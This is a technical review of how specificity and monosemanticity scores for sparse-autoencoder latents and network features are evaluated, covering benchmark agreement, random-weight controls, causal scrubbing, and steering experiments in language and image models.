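Different specificity scores tend to agree with each other, as they should if they measure something real. But features of an untrained network can score about as high as those of a trained one, when they should score lower. Changing a feature with a high score also often has little effect on the output, although many researchers expect the score to predict what the change will do.

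### Agreement between benchmarks

*CE-Bench* compares its scores with those of SAEBench, where a language model describes latents and then tries to predict from the descriptions when the latents fire. GPT-4.1 wrote CE-Bench's test material, 5,000 pairs of stories about 1,000 subjects. In one pair, the first story is about an all-powerful computer and the second is about a device that can't add two numbers.

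The benchmark has a contrastive score and an independence score. The contrastive score is the largest difference between a latent's averages on the two stories. The independence score is the largest deviation of the sum of a latent's two averages from that latent's usual sum. It should be high if some latent reacts unusually to the subject.

The researchers added the two scores and compared the sum with SAEBench for 48 autoencoders. They then tried subtracting a multiple of "sparsity", which seems to mean how many latents fire.

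| Weight of the sparsity penalty | Rank correlation with SAEBench | Pairs of autoencoders in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 70% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 76% |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 77% |

They chose a weight of 0.25 because it gave the best agreement on these same 48 autoencoders, so the correlation of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic. The exaggeration is probably small, since a weight of 1 gives 0.68. The comparison also omits an obvious baseline, sparsity alone. If the number of active latents predicts SAEBench scores well by itself, the stories may add little. The sample is also small, so even if we treat the autoencoders as independent, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.8.

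The normalisation is harder to make sense of. Before taking the maximum, the researchers rescale the differences so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, but they don't say which axis they rescale along. If they rescale across the latents for one pair of stories, the maximum is 1 for every autoencoder. They say they want to put all latents on a comparable scale, which suggests rescaling each latent across the story pairs instead. But in an autoencoder with 65,000 latents, an average of 13 would then reach their own highest value on any given pair, so the maximum would still almost always be 1. Rescaling across autoencoders would avoid this problem. The scores in their worked example, 109.3 and 195.9, must be raw values.

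Taking a maximum may also explain their finding that wider autoencoders score higher, which they attribute to better separation of concepts. The largest of 65,000 differences tends to exceed the largest of 4,000 even if the latents are no more specific.

The agreement with SAEBench is about whole autoencoders, so even a perfect correlation would not show that the latent with the largest difference is specific to computers.

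### Similarity without an image encoder

The Tversky score, from *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, allows a comparison latent by latent. A latent counts as active on an image if its activation exceeds its average on the training data. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of latents active on two images, the similarity of the images is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

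For example, if one image activates latents 1 to 4 and another activates latents 3 to 6, they share two of six latents and have a similarity of 0.33. A latent's score is the average similarity over up to 1,000 random pairs of images that activate it. (The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a more general formula with separate weights for what each object has and the other lacks. Here both weights are 1.)

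The researchers trained 54 autoencoders on activations from the image models DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2. Within each autoencoder, they compared the latents' Tversky scores with MonoScore, which instead uses an encoder to measure how similar images are. The rank correlations were between 0.22 and 0.93. They exceeded 0.75 for 16 of the 18 DINOv3 autoencoders but varied widely for CLIP.

The paper attributes the weaker agreement to CLIP's tendency to place all images close together. The average similarity between two images was 0.52 with CLIP and 0.07 with DINOv3. The CLIP average also provides the missing baseline for MonoScore, because a latent that fired on random images would score about 0.52 with this version of CLIP.

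But this can't be the whole explanation. The lowest correlations, 0.22 to 0.35, all come from CLIP BatchTopK autoencoders with an average of ten active latents per image. With 64 active latents, the same type of autoencoder on the same activations had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90. The autoencoders with the lowest correlations also represent the images poorly, since probes trained on their latents were only 56% to 71% accurate, compared with about 88% for those with 64 active latents.

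The two scores can agree and still both be poor measures of specificity. Both would probably be low for a latent that responds only to the colour red, because fire engines, tomatoes and sunsets have little else in common. Neither score penalises missed positives.

The paper also tests whether the scores predict the effect of deleting latents. For each autoencoder, the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise 100 classes of image from the latents. They then deleted the latents with the largest weights for a class, by setting them to zero, and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that class dropped. The table gives the correlation between an autoencoder's average score and the drop from deleting one latent.

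| Source of activations | Tversky score | MonoScore |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| CLIP | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| BLIP2 | 0.72 | 0.82 |

These correlations are high, but the number of active latents may account for much of them. Each autoencoder allows 10, 32 or 64 latents to fire per image. Deleting one of 10 active latents removes more information than deleting one of 64, and the autoencoders with 10 also tend to have higher Tversky scores. Comparing autoencoders with the same number of active latents would be more informative. The test also measures damage to a probe that the researchers trained, not to the image model.

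### Separability and suppression

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, use named concepts and compare whole distributions of activations. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of a neuron's activations on concept $i$, let $M$ be the average of these distributions over $k$ concepts, and let $H$ be entropy in bits. The neuron's separability is a rescaled Jensen–Shannon distance:

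$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_i H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

$D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. For a neuron that fires on 90% of one concept's examples and 10% of another's, the entropy is 1 bit for $M$ and 0.47 bits for each $f_i$, so $D$ is about 0.73.

On news stories in four categories, the average separability was 0.37 for the neurons of Gemma-2-2B, 0.65 for an autoencoder with 16,000 latents, and 0.71 for one with 65,000. The order was the same on four other datasets.

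A neuron can have high separability without being specific to one concept. For example, a neuron whose activation is about 2 for every sports story and about 4 for every business story can have a separability of 1. Fereidouni and colleagues accept this, arguing that such a neuron may still count as monosemantic because its activation reveals the category, but it is not specific to either category in the sense used here.

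Their score also favours latents that rarely fire. They assign a separability of 1 to any neuron whose activations all belong to one concept, which includes any latent that fires only once in the data. Some of the advantage of wide autoencoders may therefore come from latents with too few activations to judge.

Fereidouni and colleagues then tested whether separability predicts how cleanly one can suppress a concept. They measured the drop in a model's accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts. Full masking sets the most relevant neurons to zero, while partial methods reduce activations selectively. The paper's own partial method multiplies each activation by the estimated probability that it came from a different concept. For example, if the target concept is sports and sports stories account for 80% of activations around 3, an activation of 3 becomes 0.6.

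With this method, the difference on news stories was 0.35 for the base model and 0.60 for the 65,000-latent autoencoder. Across datasets and models, separability correlated at 0.77 with the success of partial suppression and at 0.66 with the success of full masking.

The first correlation is partly built in, because some partial methods exploit the separation between distributions. Both correlations also pool base models with autoencoders. Autoencoders have higher separability and usually better suppression, so a correlation could appear even if separability made no difference within either group. Among the autoencoders, the wider ones had higher separability and mostly better suppression, which is some evidence of a link, but they also differ in other ways.

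### Networks with random weights

A stricter test is to compute the same scores on a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies of them. In some copies, they replaced every weight with a random number, keeping each weight matrix's mean and variance. Other copies kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent input tokens) or used the model's weights from before training.

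A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents per autoencoder, then used each description to judge whether marked tokens in new texts activated the latent. In the larger models, the AUCs for trained and randomised networks were very similar. Heap and colleagues also included a control, a trained model that received a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated. The control scored close to chance, so the test is not simply too easy.

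The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still turn the same token into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can therefore learn a latent for "Paris" from a network that has learned nothing about Paris. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure that random layers preserve or amplify, but they leave the question open.

Entropy, which here measures how widely a latent's activation spreads over different tokens, did differ between trained and randomised networks. A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, where one would expect more abstract features. In randomised networks it tended to stay low, which suggests that their latents mostly detect individual tokens. However, high entropy isn't evidence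 of a good feature, since the control with random vectors also had high entropy.

The result doesn't hold for every network. The gap in scores between trained and randomised networks was larger for small models, and Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separated the two well for a one-layer transformer. Earlier work on networks trained on chess games also found much more meaningful latents in trained networks than in random ones.

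Heap and colleagues did not test contrastive scores, but the problem should apply to any score that uses only activations. A latent for Arabic script could get a nearly perfect contrastive score in a random network, because the tokens themselves reveal the script. The score would be correct, since the latent does respond only to Arabic, but it wouldn't be evidence that the network learned anything about Arabic.

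The remedy is to repeat the search on a randomised copy of the network and report both scores. For a concept that depends on context, such as "note" meaning a reminder rather than a musical note, the trained network should score clearly better than the copy. If it doesn't, the positive and negative examples probably differ in vocabulary.

### From response to role

A random network's latent for Arabic also has no useful role. The latent responds to Arabic, but the network can't use that information to predict Arabic text, or any other text. Yet researchers often move from "this feature responds only to the concept" to "the network uses this feature only for the concept". Spelled out, the argument is:

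1. The feature responds to the concept and to nothing else.
2. Its response affects the output only by indicating whether the concept is present.
3. Later layers react to changes in the feature.
4. Their reaction affects the output in a way that concerns the concept.
5. The feature has this effect by itself.
6. Therefore, the network uses the feature only for the concept.

A contrastive score supports only the first premise, that the latent is zero whenever the concept is absent, and only for inputs like those tested. The premise's one causal consequence is that setting the latent to zero can't change the network's output on inputs without the concept.

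But we can learn from this only when a feature matters, not what it does. A latent that fires only on Arabic might help the network predict Arabic words, punctuation or the author's location. The consequence also applies only to removing the feature. Activating it on a text without the concept creates a situation that does not occur naturally, and the contrastive score does not measure the effect.

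### Does only the concept's presence matter?

Huang's *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing* tests whether a neuron affects the output only by indicating whether a concept is present. If a preposition neuron works this way, replacing its response to one preposition with its response to another shouldn't change the output, and neither should the same swap between two words that aren't prepositions.

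Huang selected the ten neurons in GPT-2 small whose activations correlated most highly with an ideal preposition detector. Using 10,000 short texts, Huang replaced each neuron's activation at every position in two ways. Random replacement used the activation from any other text. Matched replacement, or scrubbing, used the activation from a text that matched the original in whether the word at that position was a preposition.

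The first measure of damage was the change in the model's loss, which depends on the probability of the correct next token. The results were erratic. For two neurons, random replacement even improved the predictions, so it was unclear what matched replacement was supposed to restore.

Huang then used the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's whole distribution over next tokens changes. By this measure, matched replacement changed the distribution less than random replacement did for all ten neurons. The reduction was largest for the three neurons with the highest correlations, though Huang considers the data too noisy to establish a trend.

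The KL divergence is more consistent partly because it can't be negative, so any change to the predictions counts as damage. It may also add little to the score that selected the neurons. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in activation. Random replacement changes the activation by an average squared amount of twice the neuron's variance, while matched replacement changes it by twice the variance within the two groups of words. If $r$ is the correlation between activation and label, the ratio of the two is

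$$\frac{\text{variance within groups}}{\text{total variance}} = 1 - r^2.$$

If the output is equally sensitive to the neuron everywhere, matched replacement should therefore reduce the damage by a share of about $r^2$, or 49% for a correlation of 0.7, whatever the neuron does. A reduction well above $r^2$ would be better evidence that only the concept's presence matters. A smaller reduction would not necessarily mean the neuron is polysemantic, because the network might use the neuron to tell "of" from "under".

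### Do later layers react?

A feature has no role if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. One test is to push the activations at an early layer gradually further along a direction and measure how far the activations near the end of the network move. Preliminary results from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models suggest that a fairly small push along the difference of means between English and Mandarin prompts moves these later activations a lot, while random directions need a much larger push. The same pattern appears for two programming languages and for gender.

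This suggests that networks suppress small changes in most directions, perhaps to limit interference between features, but respond to changes in some directions that matter to their computation. This result is encouraging for contrastive directions.

In the same tests, however, the directions of sparse autoencoder latents mostly behave like random ones, even when the latents fire strongly on the prompt. So a latent can respond to a text even though a moderate push along its direction has almost no effect.

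However, a strong reaction isn't evidence of specificity. The difference between English and Mandarin includes script, vocabulary and everything else that separates the two sets of prompts. A latent may represent something much narrower, in which case a weaker reaction would be natural. The results also cover only three contrasts, mostly at very early layers.

### Detecting and steering

A feature's effect on later layers may have little to do with the concept it detects. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure what activates a latent separately from how it affects the output. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the latent's dictionary direction would promote most if it were fed directly into the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. The output score measures how probable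 the best-ranked of the 20 becomes when they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, latents in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 fires on words such as "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated the word "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent, in layer 22, has an input score of 0, but amplifying it moderately makes the model write fluently about hair.

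These examples show that a latent can detect a word without making the model produce it. A language model predicts the next token, so an obvious use for a latent that detects "primary" is to make "school" more likely. Similarly, amplifying a latent for "contact" made a model write "lenses". Such latents may respond to only one concept and serve to predict what follows it.

The input score, however, is not a contrastive score. The hair latent doesn't fire on the word "hair", but it might respond very specifically to contexts in which someone is about to mention hair, and a contrastive score for that broader concept could be high. The study is therefore good evidence that the tokens that activate a latent are a poor guide to steering, but it doesn't prove the same of contrastive scores.

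Arad and colleagues report that selecting latents by output score makes steering two to three times as effective on AxBench. The table gives steering scores for Gemma-2-9B on a scale from 0 to 2.

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder latents, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All latents, in the new experiment | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

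Selecting latents by output score improves results by a factor of about three compared with AxBench's figures. But Arad and colleagues also got better results than AxBench without selecting any latents, possibly because they used different instructions. Compared with their own unselected latents, the improvement is 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The selection also removes concepts that have no effective latent, which makes the test easier. The output score is still useful because it identifies in advance which latents are likely to work.

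Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, test contrastive scores more directly. They rank latents by differences in average activation or firing frequency, or by related measures, and steer with the top-ranked ones. In Gemma-2-2B, steering with latents selected by average activation raised the success rate from 39% to 47% on a sentiment task and from 63% to 74% on avoiding toxic text. But adding more latents from the list did not steadily improve the results.

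Liu and colleagues also compared the top 100 latents with mixtures of the top 50 and 50 random latents from the next 100. Some of the 32 mixtures did better than the top 100. This is weaker evidence against the ranking than it may seem, because half of each mixture comes from the top of the list. If the next 100 latents were all equally useful, we would also expect about half of the mixtures to do better than the top 100.

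A low contrastive score is not a reliable sign that a latent has no role. Some low-ranked latents have directions similar to that of a linear probe for the task. Liu and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting. A latent for one narrow kind of positive review fires on few positive examples, so its contrastive score is low, but it may still push the output in the right direction. They therefore added latents whose directions resemble those of the top latents. This raised success at avoiding toxic text from 80.8% to 85.3% in Llama-2-7B for latents selected by average activation, but made almost no difference in Gemma-2-2B.

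### Swapping one direction between sentences

In a post for SaferAI, Fabien tests whether a direction carries a concept to the output by combining the activations of two sentences. One sentence begins "but her favorite color is" and the other "but his favorite color is". The test takes the first sentence's component along the direction and everything else from the second sentence. If the direction carries all the information about gender that the model uses, the model should continue as it would after the first sentence.

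In the language model GPT-J, directions from ordinary probes mostly failed this test, even though probes are meant to separate the two groups. Fabien got better results by using gradient descent to find the direction for which the swap works best. This amounts to optimising the direction's role instead of its response. The direction also worked on French sentences, although Fabien used only English ones to find it.

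As Fabien points out, a direction could pass this test without being specific to gender, because the test doesn't penalise directions that also carry many other things. Fabien therefore also measured the directions' effects on unrelated concepts, such as politics. A contrastive score could also help, because it penalises responses to negatives.

Fabien later became less enthusiastic about the method. It worked much less well on web text with the names and pronouns swapped, where removing the difference of means still worked reasonably well. Removing the learned direction also did not consistently reduce gender bias. Even a direction that gradient descent selects for its effect may therefore have that effect only on sentences like those used to find it.

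### One unit or hundreds

A feature may also have an effect only together with many others. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, study single coordinates of the residual stream in four language models and look only at whether each coordinate is positive or negative. If a coordinate is positive for a share $s$ of the tokens that belong to a concept and a share $q$ of all other tokens, its score is

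$$\frac{1 + |s - q|}{2}.$$

This score is the AUC of a yes-or-no detector that may use either sign. Nalagatla and colleagues keep every coordinate with a score of at least 0.75, which means the two shares differ by at least 50 percentage points.

For 175 concepts, with 50 example tokens each, the best single coordinate had an average score between 0.85 and 0.88, depending on the model. For random sets of tokens, this score rarely exceeded 0.65. Counting how many of the selected coordinates had the expected sign gave an almost perfect AUC. The negatives were the rest of the vocabulary, so this was a fairly easy test, but the coordinates clearly contain information about the concepts.

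Nalagatla and colleagues then reversed the signs of the selected coordinates while the model was processing text. This substantially lowered the model's logits for the concept's words, while reversing random coordinates or a set that didn't overlap with the selected one had no such effect. But the effect appeared only when they reversed more than about 200 to 500 coordinates. A single coordinate can detect a concept well even if reversing it makes no noticeable difference.

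They also found that detecting and producing a concept involve different coordinates. They used the model's output weights to work out which signs would promote a concept's words. A coordinate's importance for promoting those words was almost unrelated to how well it detects the concept, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. Similarly, Arad and colleagues found that latents rarely do both.

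A concept can require hundreds of coordinates and still have only one direction. Suppose that direction is spread equally over 2,500 coordinates. Reversing one of them reduces the projection onto the direction by 0.08%, while reversing 250 reduces it by 20%. If later layers suppress small changes, only the larger one will have a visible effect. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against attributing a concept's role to a single coordinate of the residual stream, but it doesn't rule out attributing that role to a single direction.
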